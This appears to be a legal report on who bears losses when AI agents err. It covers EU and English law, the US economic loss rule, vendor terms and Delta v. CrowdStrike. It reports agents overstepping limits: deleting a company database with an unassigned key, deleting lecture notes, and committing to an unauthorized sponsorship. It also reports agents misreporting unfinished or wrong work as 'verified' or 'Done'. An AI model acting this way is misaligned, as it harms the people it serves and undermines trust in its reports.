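A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An agent that is merely bad at its job is not defective, because the test concerns safety rather than fitness for use. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected harmful behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. A better model released later does not make the older one defective.

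The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and a causal link, but gets substantial help:

- Once the claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those rules can include a legal requirement to keep logs.
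- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A claimant suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence would be hard to use for an error rate the manufacturer had published. It cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, although a court may reduce compensation if that person was also at fault.

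These rights are strong, but they belong only to natural persons (people, not companies) and to those who take over their claims, such as insurers. They also cover only some kinds of loss.

| What happens | Can the person or firm claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless they can get them back free of charge | The data are private |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No | The freelancer uses the data for work, and some private use makes no difference |
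| An agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses at home and for work | Yes | The law excludes property only if its use is exclusively professional |
| An agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No | The claimant is a company and the data are professional |
| A traveller pays for another car because an agent lost a booking | No | The loss is only financial |

The directive also covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with financial losses that follow from any covered damage, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The directive therefore does very little about the typical losses from coding and business agents. Businesses can still sue under contract or national tort law, but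 without these presumptions.

For the claims it covers, the directive can make most parties in an agent's supply chain liable. A firm that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. A model developer can be liable alongside the agent vendor if the model is a defective component, but not if the fault lies in the vendor's design or instructions.

Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with draft laws. A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to rely on the new rules.

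### The English approach

England has no equivalent for software. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues conclude that existing law is mostly adequate. They drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. The statement does not bind the courts, but judges will probably take it seriously.

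SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically applies only when AI is part of a physical product. From 9 December, a consumer in Lithuania whose new agent deletes family photos can rely on the directive, while one in London has to prove negligence or rely on a contract. The Law Commission is reviewing English law on this point. Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland has to implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes.

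Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that, in a negligence claim over a chatbot's false statement, courts should examine whether people were careless in designing, testing or deploying the chatbot, rather than the statement itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. This is relevant to false certainty, because an agent that marks every result "verified" makes its errors harder to detect.

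English courts may also draw inferences in a claimant's favour when the defendant's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. This is less predictable than the European presumptions, but businesses can use it. A business's compensation can be reduced if it ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

The extent of developers' liability is less clear. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. But A&O Shearman says the Taskforce also conceded that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous systems liable without developing the law further.

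The Taskforce suggests that an application developer that issues updates to reduce risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could discourage developers from issuing them. A&O Shearman think this danger is small, because a developer that withholds a useful update makes harm more likely and risks breaching any duty it already has. The Taskforce also expects developers of general-purpose models to owe a duty less often than developers of narrow applications, because they can less easily foresee each use. In the invoice example, that would put most of the legal pressure on the agent vendor, which can add a check, and less on the model developer, although only the model developer can change how the model is trained to report its work.

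## Pure economic loss: why tort law leaves most of the damage with the customer

A customer who proves that an agent vendor was careless will still usually lose in tort if the mistake cost her only money, because American courts apply an economic loss rule that bars most tort claims for pure economic loss. If a delivery robot knocks down a shopkeeper, she can claim her medical bills and the earnings she loses while she recovers. But if an ordering agent leaves her shelves empty for a week, she generally cannot claim her lost earnings in tort. Herbosch notes that work on self-driving cars and medical AI has kept the liability debate focused mainly on physical harm, which only a small fraction of AI applications can cause.

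### Disappointed buyers and strangers

The name covers one rule for buyers and another for strangers, and courts justify them differently.

The rule for buyers goes back to *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). Seely bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced so violently that he could not use it normally. California's Supreme Court let him recover his payments and lost profits, but only because the manufacturer had given a written warranty. Chief Justice Roger Traynor wrote that without such a promise, the buyer bears the risk that a product will not meet his business needs. Tort law covers injuries and damage to other property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court took the same view in maritime law, after faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves.

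An older rule limits claims by people who have no contract with the defendant. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the firm that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court refused the firm's claim because it did not own the ship and had no contract with the dock. A federal court in Georgia reached a similar result after the state wrongly told some people who sat its bar exam that they had failed. They sued the company behind the exam software, but they had no contract with it, and the economic loss rule defeated their negligence and product claims.

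PocketOS is in a similar position to Seely, except that Anysphere gave no comparable warranty. The rental firms are in the position of the firm that hired the ship.

### Whether the reasons hold for a firm that clicked "accept"

The usual reason for the buyers' rule is that buyer and seller can agree in their contract who bears a loss and set the price to match. That is fairly accurate for two large companies with lawyers, but not for a small firm that accepts standard terms with one click, because nobody at the vendor would have negotiated with it.

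A small firm can still protect itself by choosing another vendor or keeping a second backup. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that market forces, in addition to liability, give companies a reason to take care when the people at risk are their own customers. But buyers cannot choose well without knowing how often each agent fails, and few vendors publish failure rates.

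A better argument for the rule is that customers know what they stand to lose and the vendor does not. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting a customer's records. The loss would be $1,000 for 900 of the vendor's customers and $100,000 for the other 100. To cover every loss in full, the vendor would need an average of $109 a year from each customer. If it could not tell whose records were valuable, it would have to charge everyone the same, and the 900 would pay $109 for protection worth $10. That is a good reason to limit what the vendor pays each customer, but not to let it pay nothing, since covering the first $1,000 of every loss would cost only $10 a customer.

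Seely was a small buyer himself. Justice Raymond Peters, writing separately in Seely's case, thought the rule should depend on the buyer's bargaining power, but American courts do not generally ask whether the buyer could have negotiated.

The main worry about letting strangers sue is that liability would have no clear limit. The PocketOS deletion hurt the rental firms, then people collecting cars, and perhaps hotels whose guests arrived late or not at all. A vendor could hardly estimate those losses in advance or insure against them. The worry is much weaker when the claimant is a paying customer, because the vendor knows who its customers are and only the size of their losses is uncertain. The small firm that clicked "accept" is a hard case for the rule, because it could not bargain and is not one of an indefinite number of claimants.

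### Four agent errors

| Agent error | Deployer's tort claim against the vendor | Outsiders' tort claims against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a database | Weak, unless the court treats data as property | Weak for firms that relied on the records |
| Pays the wrong supplier | Weak | Weak for the supplier who goes unpaid |
| Releases faulty software that stops sales | Weak, except for goods or equipment it damages | Weak for couriers and others who lose trade |
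| Leaves a security hole that exposes clients' data | Weak | Uncertain, because states disagree |

A mistaken payment is often the easiest loss to reverse. A supplier who receives $40,000 by mistake normally has to give it back, whether or not anyone was careless. The deployer needs a claim against the vendor only if the recipient has disappeared or has innocently spent the money. The economic loss rule is then an obstacle to that claim.

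The faulty release shows how arbitrary the line can be. Suppose it shuts down a supermarket chain's tills for a day, costing the chain $500,000 in profit, and switches off one shop's freezers, spoiling $20,000 of food. If the vendor was careless, tort law would let the chain recover the value of the food and the profit it would have made on it, but not the $500,000 lost at the tills, although the same mistake caused both losses.

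After the security hole, the deployer pays for an investigation and for notices to its clients, all of which is economic loss. Whether the clients can recover from the deployer depends on the state. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to protect its workers' data, and that the economic loss rule did not bar their claim. Georgia's Supreme Court found no such duty in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), after a state employee accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with thousands of people's personal details. An agent with access to email could easily make the same mistake.

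Clients who sue in federal court also have to show a concrete injury. Orrick (2026) describes a class action over stolen names and driver's licence numbers. The company allegedly took more than a year to start telling people about the theft, but the court dismissed the case because the complaint did not plausibly allege that anyone had misused the data.

### Whether lost data is damaged property

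If a court treated PocketOS's records as property, the company could claim the cost of rebuilding them and the business it lost in the meantime. Otherwise, those losses would be purely economic and the company would recover nothing in tort.

Deleting a file changes the physical state of a disk, but the disk works as well as before, and the value lay in the information. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court refused to let a pharmacy recover in tort for data it lost when its computer system failed. Courts have been more generous in other settings. An Arizona federal court held in 2000 that "physical damage" in an insurance policy included the loss of a computer's programmed settings. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a person can sue for the wrongful taking of electronic records, much as for paper ones. But that kind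 of claim requires that someone deliberately took control of the records, so it is a poor fit for a vendor's carelessness.

Even a court that accepted data as property would have to decide whether the lost data was separate from the product. When a coding agent deletes code it wrote itself, the product has arguably damaged only itself, like the turbines in *East River*. Code that staff wrote before the customer bought the agent is more likely to count as other property.

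### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest precedent in ordinary software is Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike, whose Falcon program protects computers against hackers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. In its complaint, Delta Air Lines (2024) alleged that CrowdStrike had skipped basic tests, had not released the update in stages, and had installed it on Delta's machines although Delta had not enabled automatic updates. According to Delta, testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

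Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights because of the CrowdStrike outage. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) puts the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its old systems and its refusal of help. Delta needed five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

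Delta's 2022 contract with CrowdStrike caps liability and excludes indirect and consequential losses, which could include much of an airline's loss from cancelled flights. Fortune (2024) reports that within weeks of the outage, CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's maximum liability below $10 million, less than 2% of the $500 million. Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024. On the same day, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to declare that the contract's limits applied and that it had not been grossly negligent, according to FMG Law.

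On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss the state case.

| Delta's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Goes ahead, on the allegation that one test would have revealed the error |
| Computer trespass | Goes ahead, on the allegation that CrowdStrike knowingly entered Delta's computers without permission |
| Fraud | Fails for statements made before the contract of 30 June 2022 |
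| Product liability and unfair business practices | Delta had already withdrawn both |

Reporters disagree about what happened to Delta's fraud claim. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* says the judge dismissed it, but The Star says a narrower version survives, based on a promise not to install an "unauthorized back door". The Star's reading fits the judge's words better, because the passage CRN quotes rejects only claims about statements made before the contract.

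Ellerbe left the economic loss rule intact. When Delta argued that applying it would defeat the parties' intent, she replied that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule. That reasoning may give small customers some help, since it assumes an ability to negotiate that they lack.

The trespass claim fits a recognised exception to the economic loss rule. Georgia courts allow a tort claim between contracting parties when the defendant broke a duty that the law imposes independently of their contract, and a state statute prohibits certain unauthorised uses of a computer. An agent's customer would struggle to bring the same kind of claim. PocketOS's agent used a key that nobody had given it for the job, but a court would ask whether anyone at Anysphere knew the use was unauthorised, and there is no sign that anyone did.

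Gross negligence matters mainly because of the cap in Delta's contract. Lawyers who spoke to TechTarget expected proof of gross negligence or wilful misconduct to override the cap, so nearly all of the money at stake may depend on that finding. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even the care that an inattentive person with common sense would take. Delta has not proved it yet. Ellerbe was applying the "indulgent standards" of a motion to dismiss, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

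An agent vendor that sent every customer an untested update might well be grossly negligent. It would be much harder to call a vendor grossly negligent if it had run thousands of tests, learned that its agent often reports unfinished work as done, and sold it anyway. The exception for gross negligence therefore gives vendors a reason to do some testing, but little reason to fix the misplaced confidence and missing checks that the tests reveal.

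CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the Delta case was still in discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence. Nearly two years after the outage, Delta had not won any damages from CrowdStrike.

The outage and related matters still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after expected insurance payments, the sum of the expenses in that quarterly report and the annual figures in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. But CrowdStrike calls its settlement offers to customers immaterial and says its insurers will cover them in full. Customers have turned to their own insurers. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United says every insurer on its cyber policy paid except one, which it is suing for $5 million.

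Passengers of Delta and other airlines also sued CrowdStrike and lost. The trial court held that a federal law deregulating airlines overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced, and an appeals court agreed in May 2026. That ground applies only to airlines, so a car-rental customer cannot learn from the decision whether the economic loss rule would have defeated the passengers' claims anyway.

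### False statements and professional standards

Courts also make an exception for negligent misrepresentation. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's transactions can be liable for their financial losses, provided they reasonably relied on the information and belonged to the limited group the business meant to guide. An agent that marks a bad invoice match "verified" seems at first to fit this exception well.

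But many courts reserve the claim for firms whose business is supplying information, and exclude statements that merely accompany a product. A vendor that sells market reports written by a research agent comes closer to qualifying than one whose coding agent writes "Done". The customer would also find it hard to show that its reliance was reasonable if the vendor's terms told it to check every result. A specific statement in the vendor's marketing, such as the description of guardrails in Cursor's documentation, may be a better basis for the claim, because people at the company chose the words.

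In English law, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) established a similar exception for someone who takes responsibility for a statement. A bank had given a careless reference for a customer that later failed. The advertising agency that relied on the reference still lost its case, because the bank had written that it was "without responsibility".

Many states also let clients recover financial losses from careless accountants, lawyers and other professionals. Courts measure a professional's work against the standards of the profession, which licensing bodies and long practice have made fairly definite. Programmers rarely face such claims. They generally need no licence, no single body sets their standards, and competent programmers disagree about how much testing is enough. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge in New Jersey declined to create a tort of "computer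 malpractice", reasoning that work does not carry greater liability just because it is complex and important to business.

This leaves a gap when an agent does a licensed person's job. If an accountant uses an agent and files a client's tax return late, the client can usually sue the accountant for the penalty. A firm that subscribes to the same agent directly and gets the same penalty will usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

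## Disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities in agent contracts

A customer who cannot sue in tort has to rely on what the vendor promised, and agent vendors promise very little about results. Their standard terms usually disclaim warranties (promises about how well the product works), exclude some kinds of loss, and cap liability for the rest at six or twelve months' fees. Many also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's specified losses or legal claims, and customers give more of these than they receive.

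### What the terms provide

The table compares five sets of standard terms:

- Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version effective from 8 October 2025
- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026
- OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals
- the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, for businesses
- Anysphere's terms for Cursor, as they stood in September 2026

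| | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, commercial | OpenAI, consumer | OpenAI, business | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | Service will broadly match its documentation | None ("as is") |
| Losses excluded | All, direct and indirect | Indirect loss, including lost profits and data | Indirect loss, lost profits and lost data | Indirect loss, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Indirect loss, including lost profits |
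| Cap | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claims the vendor covers | None | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property | None |
| Claims the customer covers | Any arising from use of the service or its actions | Those over the customer's data or prohibited uses | Those over its use, if the customer is a business | Those over its applications, its content or prohibited uses | Those over misuse, breach of the terms or the customer's data |
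| Who must check the output | User | Customer | User | Customer | User |

Indirect loss means the knock-on effects of a failure, such as the sales a shop misses while its ordering system is down. Lawyers can argue about whether the cost of rebuilding deleted records is direct or indirect. Anthropic's consumer terms avoid that argument by excluding direct loss too, so their liability cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce the exclusion.

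OpenAI has since replaced its business agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archive's record of the January 2026 version, shows the same exclusion of indirect loss and summarises the cap as 12 months' fees. Salesforce, which sells business agents, has for years used a similar standard agreement, in which it promises that its services will match their documentation and caps liability at 12 months' fees.

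Some vendors have added terms specifically for agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for supervising them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user has to raise the error with the bank or payment provider. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* defines "output" to include an agent's actions as well as its text and code, so any clause about output can also cover actions such as deleting a database.

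Coding tools have similar terms. In June 2025, Anysphere added its clause making users bear the risks of Cursor's suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). GitHub's older terms for its Copilot coding assistant, which ConductAtlas has archived, leave customers with "all responsibility" for their code, including suggestions they use. Replit, which lets people build and run software with an agent, says that use of its platform is "entirely at your own risk" in terms ConductAtlas has also archived.

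The indemnities can cost a customer more than the liability cap does. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on OpenAI's model, and the agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket. If the passenger sued OpenAI, the May 2025 agreement would require the travel company to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap, because the claim concerns the company's own application. If the same mistake cost the travel company money directly, it could usually recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI.

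### How common these terms are

Liability caps tied to fees are normal for all kinds of subscription software. In Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026), 96% of subscription agreements cap liability at the amount of the fees. Caps at half the fees fell from 7% of agreements in 2024 to 2.5% in 2026.

Common Paper supplies free standard contracts, and every agreement it studied started from one of them, so some of the uniformity comes from the template. The 16,140 signed agreements, from 2,223 companies, also include confidentiality agreements and contracts with early test customers. Only about half of the subscription agreements mention AI.

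AI clauses are changing faster than liability caps. One in five subscription agreements now has a negotiated change to its AI terms, up from fewer than one in 25 in 2024. Many of these changes protect customers by prohibiting vendors from training on customer data. But Common Paper also found vendors adding clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

AI contracts seem to promise less than ordinary software contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's legal technology centre, reports figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts:

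| Share of contracts | AI vendors | Subscription software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promise that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or the date of the sample, so small differences like the one in the first row may mean nothing. The gap in promises about documentation is large enough to take more seriously. She also writes that AI vendors' caps are often lower than the industry norm, but her figures show only how many contracts have a cap. Neither set of figures weights contracts by value, so a bank's contract counts the same as a small shop's.

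### The professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had deleted a year of William Baude's constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus during a job that involved renumbering pages. The files were in Dropbox, and Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago, got them back. If he had lost them permanently, he could have recovered very little compensation under Anthropic's standard terms.

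Suppose the notes covered 50 lectures and each took three hours to rewrite. At $100 an hour, the loss would be $15,000. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when people use the Claude Code and Cowork agents through those plans. The cap would be $100 for a free user, $120 (0.8% of the loss) for someone paying $20 a month, and $1,200 for someone paying $200 a month. Even two hours spent recovering the files would be worth $200, more than the $20 subscriber could claim.

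Those figures are upper limits. The consumer terms exclude all damages and make the user responsible for the agent's actions, so Anthropic would argue that it owed nothing.

If the university had bought the subscription on Anthropic's commercial terms, the cap would be a year of its fees, which might easily exceed $15,000. But the university would normally have to bring the claim, and Anthropic could rely on the exclusion of liability for lost data. When a large customer has a small loss, the exclusions can limit what it recovers more than the cap does.

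The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent such losses. Suppose one user in 1,000 loses $15,000 this way each year. The average loss is $15 per user, but a vendor with a $120 cap would pay at most $0.12 per user. A safeguard that prevented every deletion for $1 per user would cost the vendor more than it saved in payouts, although customers would be much better off.

### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

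American courts usually enforce disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities between businesses, even if the customer accepted them with a click. The main exceptions come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Its sales rules cover goods. Courts disagree about whether they also cover subscription software, but judges often apply them by analogy.

Section 2-316 lets a seller disclaim the promises that the law would otherwise imply, such as the promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. A written disclaimer has to be conspicuous, which is why these clauses are often in capital letters. The words "as is" usually disclaim these promises too.

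If a contract expressly promises that an agent will ask before deleting files, the vendor can't cancel that promise with an "as is" clause. Promises in marketing are harder to enforce. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, the written documents are the whole agreement, and courts often refuse to use earlier statements to add to a contract with a clause like that.

Section 2-719 lets sellers limit the customer's remedies, unless the limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose". Chatlos Systems, whose computer malpractice claim failed, won damages under this rule. National Cash Register had limited its responsibility to correcting errors, and then couldn't get most of the computer system to work. The courts eventually awarded Chatlos about $202,000, more than four times the $46,020 price, although they enforced the exclusion of indirect loss. An enforceable cap equal to the price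 would have cut the award by more than three quarters. Vendors now guard against this outcome. OpenAI's business agreement and Anysphere's terms both provide that the cap still applies if a limited remedy fails.

Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, generally one that is very one-sided and that the customer had no real chance to notice or negotiate. Businesses seldom win on this ground, but in *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California court refused to enforce a disclaimer and an exclusion of indirect loss against a farming company whose new tomato-sorting equipment had failed. The terms were in a printed form, and the buyer knew far less about the equipment than the seller. A small firm that accepts an agent vendor's terms online could make a similar argument, though it would be weaker if the terms were in clear capital letters or other vendors were available.

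Gross negligence is another exception. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a grossly negligent company can't rely on a clause limiting damages to a nominal sum. In that case, an alarm company's dispatcher had ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. A $100 cap could well count as nominal, but a cap equal to a large customer's annual fees might not. OpenAI's business agreement includes an exception for gross negligence, which ConductAtlas shows is still in the 2026 version. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such exception, so a customer would have to persuade an arbitrator that the law requires one.

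Most of these disputes would go to arbitration, because Anthropic's commercial terms and both OpenAI agreements require it. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's consumer terms also prohibit class actions. OpenAI lets individuals use a small claims court instead, or opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. But few people would pursue a $120 claim alone. Arbitration is also usually private, so it does little to settle what the law is.

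British law gives businesses more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability only as far as is reasonable. In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers* (1996), the supplier's software overstated the number of people liable for a local tax, so the council set the tax too low and lost £1.3 million. The supplier's terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed, though it reduced the damages.

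The case is a useful precedent for a British business whose agent reports a wrong figure, but the business may not be able to rely on it against every vendor. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, apply Irish law to customers in the UK and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin.

European Union law protects consumers more than businesses. Under Directive 93/13/EEC, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance between the parties. Directive (EU) 2019/770 requires digital services to have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect. A vendor can fall below that standard only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortcoming and the consumer separately agrees to it, so a general warning that output may be wrong is unlikely to be enough. If the service falls short, the consumer can demand a fix, a price reduction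 or an end to the contract. Whether the vendor must also pay for deleted files depends on national law. These protections might not apply to a professor in Paris with Baude's problem, because writing lectures is professional work.

### Why vendors cover copyright claims

If someone sues a business customer claiming that Claude's output infringes copyright, Anthropic promises to defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment, with no cap. The promise also covers claims about Anthropic's training data. OpenAI makes a similar uncapped promise about output. Smaller vendors offer less protection. Only a third of the AI contracts in TermScout's sample cover intellectual property claims by outsiders.

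Vendors do not explain in their terms why they cover copyright claims but not losses from wrong output, though copyright claims are easier for them to manage. The vendor chose the training data, which customers can't inspect. It probably has to defend the same practices in lawsuits against itself, so covering its customers adds less to its costs. The indemnity also applies only when a third party brings a claim, and the vendor controls the defence. Losses from wrong output are far more frequent, and usually only the customer knows how large they are.

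The invoice-matching agent from the earlier example gets 3% of matches wrong, and each error costs $200, so covering every error would cost the vendor $6 per invoice on average. The vendor would have to add about that much to its price, and a customer who could catch errors for less would be paying for coverage it didn't need.

Vendors also limit their copyright indemnities. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer turned off or ignored relevant safety features, modified the output, or combined it with products from elsewhere. The last exclusion could remove much of the protection for programmers, who almost always combine generated code with other code.

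The condition about safety features could work for agents' actions too. A vendor might agree to pay for restoring data that its agent deletes if the customer had left the confirmation step on and kept a separate backup. Customers would still have a reason to be careful, and the vendor would have a reason to make the confirmation step work. This arrangement would suit rare, serious errors better than routine ones like the invoice mistakes, whose cost customers can predict and budget for.

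### Other ways to share the loss

Some vendors charge only when an agent achieves a result. For example, Intercom launched its Fin customer-service agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. This pricing gives the vendor a reason to improve the agent's success rate, but the vendor usually risks only its fee. If the invoice agent's vendor charged $1 per correct match, the agent's 30 monthly errors would cost the vendor $30 in lost fees and the customer $6,000.

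Payment by outcome encourages verification only if someone checks the outcome, for instance by waiting to see whether the supplier disputes the payment. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so it could charge the same fee for a confident wrong answer as for a correct one.

Service-level agreements set performance targets and give customers a credit if the vendor misses them. Common Paper found them in 26% of subscription agreements, a slightly smaller share than in 2024. They typically cover the share of time the service is available and how fast the vendor responds to problems. An agent could meet these targets and still be wrong 3% of the time. A vendor could promise a maximum error rate instead, but the two sides would need to agree on a test and on who runs it.

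Customers can also negotiate a higher cap for named risks. Common Paper found such caps in 6.9% of agreements in 2026, up from 4.1% a year earlier. A cap of twice the fees is now more common than a cap of five times the fees. Its template's default list of risks for a higher cap includes confidentiality, privacy and security, and indemnities, but not wrong output. Unlimited liability for some claims has spread faster, from 1.1% of agreements to 10.2%, but it tends to cover extreme conduct such as fraud or gross negligence.

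Vendors have a reasonable case for some cap on liability, because they usually can't tell how much each customer stands to lose. Anthropic's consumer terms and Anysphere's terms both state that the company would not offer the service without these limits. One faulty update could also harm many customers at once. If it destroyed files and cost 10,000 customers $15,000 each, the losses would total $150 million, but a cap of $120 per customer would limit payouts to $1.2 million.

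But this doesn't explain why the limit should be so close to the price of the service. A cap of five times annual fees for deletions the user never confirmed would raise the maximum payout in this example to $12 million. The vendor could still calculate its exposure in advance, and it would have ten times as much to lose by leaving out the confirmation step.

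## When an agent's mistake binds the business that uses it

A business that uses an AI agent can end up owing money because of the agent's mistake. If the agent mistakenly promises a refund or places an order, the customer or supplier will usually claim against the business, because that is who they were dealing with. The claim depends first on attribution, the rules for when an act done through software or another person counts as a firm's own. If the agent's act does count as the firm's own, a court still has to decide whether it made a contract, broke one or wrongfully harmed someone.

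### Tools, agents and employees

Courts can connect an AI agent's act to a firm in three ways. The simplest is to treat the software as a tool. If a shop's till overcharges a customer, the shop has overcharged her, and a court doesn't need to ask what the till was authorized to do. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* takes this view, noting that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their actions to their owners.

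Agency law covers people who act for others. An agent's deal binds the firm if the agent had actual authority, which comes from the firm's instructions or the nature of the job. It also binds the firm if the agent had apparent authority, meaning the firm's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could make the deal. A firm can also ratify an unauthorized deal by knowingly keeping its benefit, which makes the deal binding after the fact.

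Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An employer is usually liable if a delivery driver hits someone while on a short detour, but not if the driver has taken the van to the beach for the day. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents that drift from their task.

An AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, points out that agency requires the agent's consent, and that an AI system cannot appear in court or pay damages. A human agent who exceeds her authority, by contrast, may have to compensate the other side herself. Lawyers still borrow the rules of agency because the rules help them examine what a business allowed its software to do and what it led customers to believe.

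Whether the law treats an AI system as a tool or an agent can change whether its user is bound by a deal it makes. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. If the law treated the AI as his tool, the promise would count as his own. Under agency law, he could argue that he never authorized the spending and that an agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it. No court had to choose between these approaches, because he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

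Vicarious liability is harder to apply to AI agents. It makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and software cannot be careless in the legal sense. Someone harmed by a firm's AI agent may therefore have to prove that the firm itself was careless in choosing, instructing or checking it, which someone harmed by a careless clerk would not have to do. Replacing the clerk with an agent could reduce the firm's liability, at least for harm to people who have no contract with it.

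### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline had no such rule, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. After Moffatt travelled, the airline refused to refund the difference.

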